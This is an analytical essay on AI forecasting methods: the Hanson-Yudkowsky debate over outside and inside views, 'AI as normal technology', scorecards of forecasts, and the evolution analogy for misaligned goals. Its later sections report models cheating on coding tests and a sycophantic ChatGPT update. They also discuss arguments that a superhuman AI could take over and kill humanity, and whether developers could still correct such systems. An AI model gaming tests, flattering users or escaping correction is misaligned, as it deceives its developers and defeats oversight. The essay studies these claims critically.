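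The article also gives causes. Hanson thought the next jump would probably come from machines that could do most human mental work, most likely computer copies of particular human brains. People could make such workers much faster than they can raise and educate children. Computing also gets cheaper faster than the economy grows, and heavier use of computers would speed up their improvement. This rough causal model is a good reason to expect much faster growth, but the figure of a few weeks comes only from the pattern.

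Hanson wrote that it would be foolish to expect all the patterns to continue, but also pretty foolish to ignore them. He complained on his blog that the published article opened too boldly. It says he expects a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, while his last draft said only that one just as dramatic may come.

### Plato and the candle

Hanson also described the forecast in a blog post of 20 June 2008, calling it an outside view and warning readers to expect excuses for why the next singularity would be an exception. Yudkowsky replied the next day with *The Outside View's Domain*, a dialogue between Plato and an invented critic named Phaecrinon. Plato argues that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so life must come from death as death comes from life. He concludes that our souls must exist in Hades. When Phaecrinon objects that sleep and death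 are different, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view and says that managers whose projects run late also insist that their project is different.

Phaecrinon asks why life is not more like a candle, which burns down and doesn't light again the next day. Plato finds it self-evident that life belongs with the cyclical processes. Phaecrinon mainly argues that two people who find different classes self-evident have no way to settle the matter. If they argued about what happens inside a dying body, they could at least hope to test their claims.

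Yudkowsky gives Plato some good replies. One is that a poor estimate may still be the best available. When Phaecrinon points out that engineers take the inside view to calculate how a new bridge will behave, Plato answers that we trust them because such calculations have succeeded before. Plato also speaks last, saying that people who argue about inner workings may agree more easily and still be wrong, while either of two conflicting outside views might be more accurate.

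Hanson disliked the parable. He replied in comments that he had only ever meant outside views to get as much attention as inside views, not to override them. He agreed that comparisons become less useful as the things compared differ more, but he saw no sharp point at which they become useless.

### Three kinds of problem

Yudkowsky set out his own position in "The Weak Inside View", which he published on the same day as *Failure By Analogy*. He divides forecasting problems into three kinds:

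- **Problems whose parts are precisely predictable.** Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket before anyone launches it. He calls this the strong inside view.
- **Problems that resemble many earlier ones in their causes, where people tend to be too optimistic.** Here the outside view wins, as it does with shopping and essays.
- **Problems that are new, because the underlying causes have changed.** The outside view fails here, since people only argue about which past cases are similar. The best that anyone can do is the weak inside view, which means picturing the causes and drawing loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the support is lopsided.

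Yudkowsky called reasoning "surface" when it carries a generalisation across a change in the causes that produced it. His example is Moore's Law, the long-running trend for computing power to double every year or two. He wouldn't bet against extending the trend from 2008 to 2015, because human engineers would still be producing it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil extended it past the point where $1,000 buys a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky argued that much faster minds might be designing the chips by then, while the old trend describes only what engineers achieved with human neurons.

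If those minds ran a million times faster than ours, they would do eighteen months of thinking in about 47 seconds. Yudkowsky declined to predict a new doubling time, but he said progress ought to speed up and that he would be "downright indignant" if it slowed.

Chip-making also depends on factories and experiments, which wouldn't run a million times faster, but the modest conclusion of "faster" probably still holds. Hanson, however, also expected an enormous speed-up. He and Yudkowsky disagreed over whether one AI would race ahead alone, and the speed of an engineer's thoughts doesn't settle that. Hanson made this point under the post, where he asked Yudkowsky for the analysis that led him to expect a single machine suddenly able to take over the world.

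Yudkowsky sketched an answer in a later comment, writing that when a system puts its gains directly into its ability to make further gains, its progress either stays flat or explodes. Hanson replied that this depended on which innovations raise the rate of growth, a question that economists had studied closely.

At the end of "The Weak Inside View", Yudkowsky asked Hanson how surprised he would be if his series of growth modes didn't continue. Hanson gave this a probability of a quarter to a half and said it would be only "one or two bits of surprise", which is about as surprising as a coin landing heads once, or twice in a row. Hanson never claimed that this outcome should shock him, so the "So what?" test from *Failure By Analogy* does little to weaken his argument. But he still thought the series was at least as likely as not to continue, which is a strong conclusion to draw from three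 jumps.

### The hammer

Hanson's main reply came on 19 November, in "Abstraction, Not Analogy". He argued that people always reason with abstractions, by which he meant descriptions that keep some details of a thing and drop others. He thought the useful question was which abstraction suits the purpose, and that the contrast between surface analogies and inside views was the wrong one.

Hanson used a hammer to show that whether a feature is deep or shallow depends on our purpose. To work out how hard a hammer hits, we need its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in the recoil, and we can ignore its colour. To decide whether to hang it on a wall as decoration, we need its colour and texture. Comparing a hammer to a mask by colour and texture is therefore a surface analogy for someone packing a toolbox but a deep one for someone decorating a room. Hanson claimed that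 the study of economic growth and innovation supplies suitable abstractions for the arrival of machine minds, and that the arrival of farming and industry is relevantly similar in those terms.

Yudkowsky had already granted much of this the day before, when he wrote that whether something counts as surface or deep depends on the change one is trying to extrapolate across. The remaining question was whether self-improving AI is similar to farming and industry in the ways that matter.

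In *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Yudkowsky answers that an abstraction marks off a set of things to be lumped together when making predictions. Using one word, "singularity", for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI therefore comes close to assuming Hanson's conclusion. He also points out that the predictions in the hammer examples all come from looking at the hammer itself, not from grouping it with other objects. Hanson had said that how hard a hammer is to carry depends on its volume and mass, but a ten-foot pin has little of either and is very annoying to pack. We see at once that shape matters too, because we can picture packing the pin.

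Hanson denied that his abstractions were an arbitrary list of past events. He said thousands of researchers had tested them over decades on systems that grow as their knowledge grows, which is also how Yudkowsky described a self-improving AI. He had already complained that Yudkowsky had worked out most of his own abstractions himself. One reader made the related point that Yudkowsky's "optimization process", which covers both natural selection and human thought, is as broad a category as Hanson's "singularity".

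The appeal to testing is weaker than it sounds. Economists had tested models of steady growth, and had modelled the industrial revolution as a move from one growth rate to another. But Hanson wrote in his paper that, to his knowledge, nobody had formally modelled the whole of human history as a sequence of growth modes. The inference from past jumps to the size of the next one was his own, and it had been tested about as little as Yudkowsky's ideas. Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky raised this.

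### Reference class tennis

The argument returned in January 2010, when a LessWrong user called taw applied the outside view to the Singularity, which there meant roughly the runaway self-improvement of AI. People have often believed that a new world was coming, for good or evil, and taw put the success rate of such beliefs at 0%. Taw counted belief in the Singularity among them and so gave the Singularity a very low probability.

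Readers objected that a new world did arrive with the industrial revolution. The statistics also don't support a figure as low as "0%". Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a run of trials, gives about a 1% chance of success after a hundred straight failures. The rule also assumes that the next trial is like the earlier ones, which was the point in dispute.

Yudkowsky answered in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. He noted that taw and Hanson had both taken the outside view, yet taw expected nothing to happen and Hanson expected an economic explosion. He called this "reference class tennis". He said that if he had to play, he would class self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, and conclude that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too cautious. He added that, whatever happened, somebody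 could say afterwards that it had resembled the reference class they chose.

To show when past cases are enough to make a prediction, Yudkowsky imagined well over a hundred records of students who planned to finish their homework about nine days early but finished only a day or two early. A new student with the same history says he will finish eight days early this time. One can safely predict from the records alone that he will finish a day early, because his case is like another ball drawn from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. This works only if the new case resembles the earlier ones about as closely as they resemble each other, and if much the same causes are at work in all of them.

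Hanson's forecast fails Yudkowsky's test because there are only three jumps and little reason to think the same forces caused them all. The likeness condition alone wouldn't rule it out, because brains, hunting, farming and industry differ so much from one another that AI may not stand out. Economists still draw outside views from very long records, as Roodman (2026) does with world output since 10,000 BCE, but a longer record doesn't add many jumps.

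Hanson protested in the first comment under the post. He wrote that he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and had done much more than project a new jump from the last three, so it was unfair to describe him as wanting to stop the gathering of arguments. He saw inside and outside views as ends of a continuum, with outside views closer to widely known surface features and inside views relying on longer chains of inference. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson didn't usually try to halt discussion, but maintained that Hanson had done so in his June 2008 post by attributing further argument to a wish to show off inside knowledge. Another reader thought this was too harsh, since Hanson had only predicted that a certain kind of evidence would be poor.

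Yudkowsky then asked what anyone was supposed to do after Hanson had said that his own reference class was better because his abstractions were closer to the surface. Hanson suggested examining what each abstraction leaves out and how well it has served other people who used it. That is a fair test, but neither of them had much evidence to offer under it. Hanson didn't explain how to choose between two classes when both look reasonable and neither has a record. In 2008, Yudkowsky had wondered how often the weak inside view had beaten surface extrapolation when the two conflicted, and he couldn't think of a single historical case.

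## Later disputes over AI forecasts and Yudkowsky's own analogies

### What people came to call an outside view

In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people should stop using the term "outside view". Two years earlier, after reading the research on good forecasters, he had urged others to take the outside view more often. Since then he had noticed people, himself included, using the term for extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, adjusting a guess for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses still involved a reference class. People called Cotra's forecast, which was based on the brain's computing power, both an "outside view" and an "inside view".

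The experiments that support the outside view involve reference classes. Students who misjudged when they would finish their essays could have consulted their record with earlier essays, but the feeling that an idea is too weird isn't based on any such record. Someone who moves a forecast back ten years because they think people exaggerate the importance of AI is still using intuition to choose the size of the adjustment.

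Yudkowsky replied that people would just start calling all of this "reference class forecasting". In his view, anyone who collects five historical events with the same outcome and adds AI as the sixth is drawing an analogy. Another reader answered that even a forecast about Christmas shopping takes judgment, since the forecaster must decide whether to count the last ten years or every year of adult life. That is true, but either choice gives nearly the same prediction, whereas with AI the choice of reference class can determine the forecast, as Hanson and taw had shown.

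One reader wanted to keep the term "outside view", arguing that most intellectuals still pay too little attention to outside views. Kokotajlo asked which kind of outside view the reader meant. He knew of evidence that people neglect reference classes, but of none that they neglect the other methods on his list.

### AI as normal technology

Much of the recent argument about AI and the economy compares AI with a few earlier technologies, so it is reasoning by analogy by Yudkowsky's standard. The best-known example is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They use "normal" to reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, not to suggest that its effects will be minor.

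Their case starts with a chain of steps in which researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to make full use of them. In his slides of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan traces these steps from language models to AI code editors to individuals making simple apps. Benefits and harms arrive when people use AI, so a sudden jump in a model's abilities need not cause a sudden change in the world.

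Someone who had never heard of electricity could follow this argument, so it passes Yudkowsky's second test. The evidence for it also comes largely from AI itself. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which most American doctors used AI for something, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. Doctors have to consider malpractice suits and professional codes no matter how capable the model is.

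However, the chain doesn't include how long each step takes. The estimate of decades comes from earlier technologies. Electricity took decades to raise productivity measurably, partly because factory owners had to replace one big steam engine with many small motors and rearrange the floor around them. AI reaches people through computers and phones they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this removes one bottleneck, but think it has probably made adoption only slightly faster. They may be right, but they can't infer that from the history of electricity, because electricity never had this advantage.

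Others use the same history to argue that AI is spreading exceptionally fast. Anthropic (2025), which sells AI, reported that 40% of American employees used it at work, up from 20% in 2023, and that the internet took about five years to reach the level of adoption AI reached in two. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access to a tool is different from reliance on it. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose them on any given day.

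*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's choice of measures and adds that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. "Normal" is a soothing word, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but the essay's appeal doesn't show that its conclusion is wrong.

The economic figures do not settle the matter either. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the lack of a visible effect on the whole economy could equally reflect slow adoption or an early stage in which productivity stalls while firms reorganise, before it climbs.

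The strongest objection to the comparison with electricity is that AI might do the adapting itself. People took decades to redesign factories for electricity, but that pace may not apply if AI systems can redesign workplaces and write the software that connects everything. Yudkowsky had made the same objection to Kurzweil's use of Moore's Law.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the AI, in laws and institutions, and that a system can't remove them by improving its own design. This causal argument is reasonable, and it gives grounds to expect some delay even with very capable AI, but not decades of it. They admit in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself recursively. In July 2026 Narayanan, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, called the framework "sort of a causal model" and said it holds unless there is a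 discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. Electricity is therefore a useful guide as long as people do most of the adapting, but the critics' main worry is that people won't be the ones doing it.

### How the forecasts turned out

In 2023 a LessWrong user went through the roughly 700 pages of the Foom debate and scored Hanson's and Yudkowsky's side predictions by asking whose followers would have been more surprised by later events. Five questions had fairly clear answers.

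| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a good route to AI? | No | Promising | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or computer copies of brains? | AI | Copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can different AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements to one AI spread to others? | Mostly not | Yes | Hanson |
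| What matters more for progress? | Algorithms | Computing power and stored knowledge | Hanson |

The scorer concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, but said that a different weighting could make it a draw or a clear win for Hanson. The scorer also credited Hanson's policy of relying on abstractions that had already made successful predictions.

The individual answers don't match the methods so neatly. Yudkowsky doubted that AIs could share knowledge partly because no two of the designs he saw at conferences could do so, which is extrapolation from the field as it was in 2008. Hanson expected designs to converge because new technologies usually start in many styles and then settle on one. He was using a reference class, but he also gave a causal reason, which was that popular designs gain from scale and from having many users.

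In the dispute over Cyc, Hanson trusted the lesson its creator had drawn from an earlier project. Yudkowsky proposed replacing the English names in such a program with random symbols to see what it could still do. He thought Cyc could then do only a little mathematics. This test closely resembles his test of explaining a design to someone who has never seen a brain, and it gave the right answer about Cyc.

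The question about algorithms has changed most since 2023. The scorer wrote then that algorithms had not been as important as Yudkowsky claimed. Kaplan's account of the 2026 models, in which algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains, supports Yudkowsky's view much more. But Yudkowsky had also guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008. At a hundred billion operations a second, such a computer would need about thirty million years to perform 10^26 operations, the ceiling Kaplan gives for training most of those models. Running a trained model takes far less computation than training it, so this doesn't strictly refute the guess, but it does show how much hardware people needed to develop a useful model.

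The scorer left open how much AI would depend on existing human knowledge. In 2023 the most general systems learned mainly by imitating human writing, which favoured Hanson's view that such knowledge matters a lot. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, as one of the four drivers of progress. This supports Yudkowsky's side a little, although the models still start from human text.

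Todd mainly wanted to compare recent forecasts with what happened. The FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts below are his own, and he was more bullish on both than most forecasters.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
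| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026, with hundreds of other important open problems solved by October |

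Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that someone who heard them promise something within six months and expected it in six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. But most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on output or employment yet, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have said the same.

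A detailed model of the future also did fairly well. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, describes AI research speeding itself up until it produces superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised this estimate to about 75% in July. They were grading their own work, and they had already gotten 75% when they averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. But Todd, who puts the figure at 70% to 90%, also counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

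The forecasting results do not establish that the inside view works better. Superforecasters are known for starting from past frequencies, and company leaders reason from what they see in their laboratories, but the groups also differed in what they knew. The leaders knew about unreleased models and spending plans, and the experts knew more about AI than the superforecasters did. Leaders also have commercial reasons to sound optimistic, and anyone with that bias would have scored well over eighteen months of unusually fast progress.

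The forecasts also mixed methods. Todd says he went wrong mainly by placing his forecasts about halfway between a faster trend that had begun in 2024 and the slower one before it. He would have done better by extending the faster trend, and extending a trend is on Kokotajlo's list of outside views. He could not have determined from the older data which trend to use. A fair comparison would have two groups use different methods on the same information, and none of these records comes from such an experiment.

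Causal reasoning can also produce doubtful predictions. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. They reasoned that skilled teams with simple tools already achieve nearly all the accuracy possible. A year later, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on a standard test. In one tournament that August, AI agents held five of the top ten places, and the leading agent had 661 points to the best human's 621. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance on traditional questions.

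This doesn't quite refute the prediction, because if both sides are near the limit of what anyone can foresee, they should perform about equally well. The prediction will fail if the machines keep outperforming well-equipped human teams, which is a clearer test than the comparison with electricity provides.

### The analogy from evolution

Yudkowsky's own best-known argument about AI relies on an analogy. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, yet it produced people who use contraception. They inherited desires that used to lead to children, and many now satisfy those desires without having children. Yudkowsky argues that training may likewise give an AI goals its designers never intended.

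Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, use the comparison in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), along with other examples such as ice cream and peacocks' tails. They conclude that AI trained by anything like current methods will want strange things, and that once it is more powerful than humanity, it will kill everyone as a side effect of getting what it wants.

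Stated this simply, the argument has the form that Yudkowsky condemned in *Failure By Analogy*. Evolution produced minds with unintended goals. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's connections in small steps to reduce its errors, resembles evolution because both make repeated small changes that improve a score. So gradient descent should produce unintended goals too.

Quintin Pope objects that evolution and gradient descent work differently. Evolution selects genes, which set up a brain's learning process and some crude rewards, and a person's desires then develop over a lifetime. Gradient descent adjusts the network itself. Pope also argues that modern people grow up with ice cream, eat it and find it rewarding, and that nobody grew up among our distant ancestors and then moved to a world that had it. He compares ancestral and modern people to two AIs trained on different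 data, which nobody would expect to turn out the same.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) add in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the genome holds very little information compared with the brain, and nothing that an animal learns during its life, so evolution has only coarse control over behaviour. They think gradient descent is more like human learning, where results are easier to predict. For instance, a child raised where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

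The objection about mechanism greatly weakens any inference from how far humans strayed to how far AIs will. The example of the child is less convincing, because children have evolved social instincts that a network lacks, though a network does learn from an enormous amount of human writing. To meet the 2008 standard, Barnett and colleagues need to explain what would cause gradient descent to instil a value as reliably as a culture does.

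Yudkowsky's best reply is that human evolution is a counterexample to the assumption that a mind trained hard enough on a simple target will come to want that target. He used the case this way in "AGI Ruin", a list of arguments he published in 2022, and added that he saw deep theoretical reasons to expect the same result again. Roughly, the reasons are that training keeps the first workable solution it finds, and that a mind can do well in training without wanting what the training measured.

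Human evolution can serve as a counterexample even though it works differently from gradient descent, because a counterexample only has to be real. But it refutes only the sweeping claim, not the narrower view, held by Barnett and colleagues, that gradient descent on well-chosen data gives fairly predictable results.

The theoretical reason matters more, and it doesn't rely on comparisons with humans or evolution. By finely adjusting a network's connections, developers can control what it does on the training examples, but many different sets of goals could produce the same behaviour on those examples and different behaviour elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about friendly chatbots, writing that many goals could lead an AI to enjoy acting nice. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of a coworker who brings in homemade cookies but might be planning to poison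 the office. We trust the coworker, though, because we know a lot about people, and we know much less about AI motives. The cookie example therefore shows that we need evidence to suspect an AI, but not that we have enough evidence to trust one.

Barnett and colleagues also accuse the book of arguing by parable. Nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is a story, and one of the three parts is entirely fiction about an AI called Sable. By their count, the chapter on why AIs will have the wrong goals contains about 800 words of conversation between two aliens, over 1,400 words about an imaginary company, and effectively no empirical research.

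A story can be a fair way to explain a mechanism, so the word count alone is weak evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares's dragon analogy is harder to defend. When others suggest that AI might gain power slowly enough for people to correct it, they reply that it hardly matters how fast enslaved dragons grow up, since the adults will roast you anyway. Barnett and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether slow-growing dragons would be easier to tame, because dragons don't exist. The analogy fails the "So what?" test because it would give nobody grounds for shock if a slowly improving AI did prove correctable.

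Better evidence comes from AI systems themselves. The book's online appendix includes models that cheat on coding tasks and an update that made ChatGPT extremely flattering. Barnett and colleagues say such behaviour looks human, not alien. That is a fair objection to the word "alien", but a model that cheats to pass a test is still doing something its developers didn't want, even after training meant to make it useful. Barnett and colleagues themselves consider this kind of cheating and flattery the most plausible sort of future risk.

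The dispute is then whether developers will be able to correct such faults in much more powerful systems. Barnett and colleagues think they will. They cite cars and planes, which people made safer by trial and correction, and Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. These analogies are no better than the book's, but Barnett and colleagues also have stronger evidence. OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 as the company found and fixed problems. This evidence comes from AI systems themselves, although none of those models was powerful enough to test the book's predictions.

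The example of human evolution is enough to make a designer doubt that training will produce the intended goals. In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted designers to believe their AI was friendly only if the evidence forced them to, and by that standard a serious doubt is already a reason not to build it. But the book makes a stronger claim, that AI preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however the AI was trained. Someone who knew only how human desires evolved would have no right to be indignant if a trained AI turned out to want roughly what its makers intended. To show that misalignment is almost certain rather than just possible, Yudkowsky and Soares need an account of which goals gradient descent tends to produce, and human evolution can't provide one.
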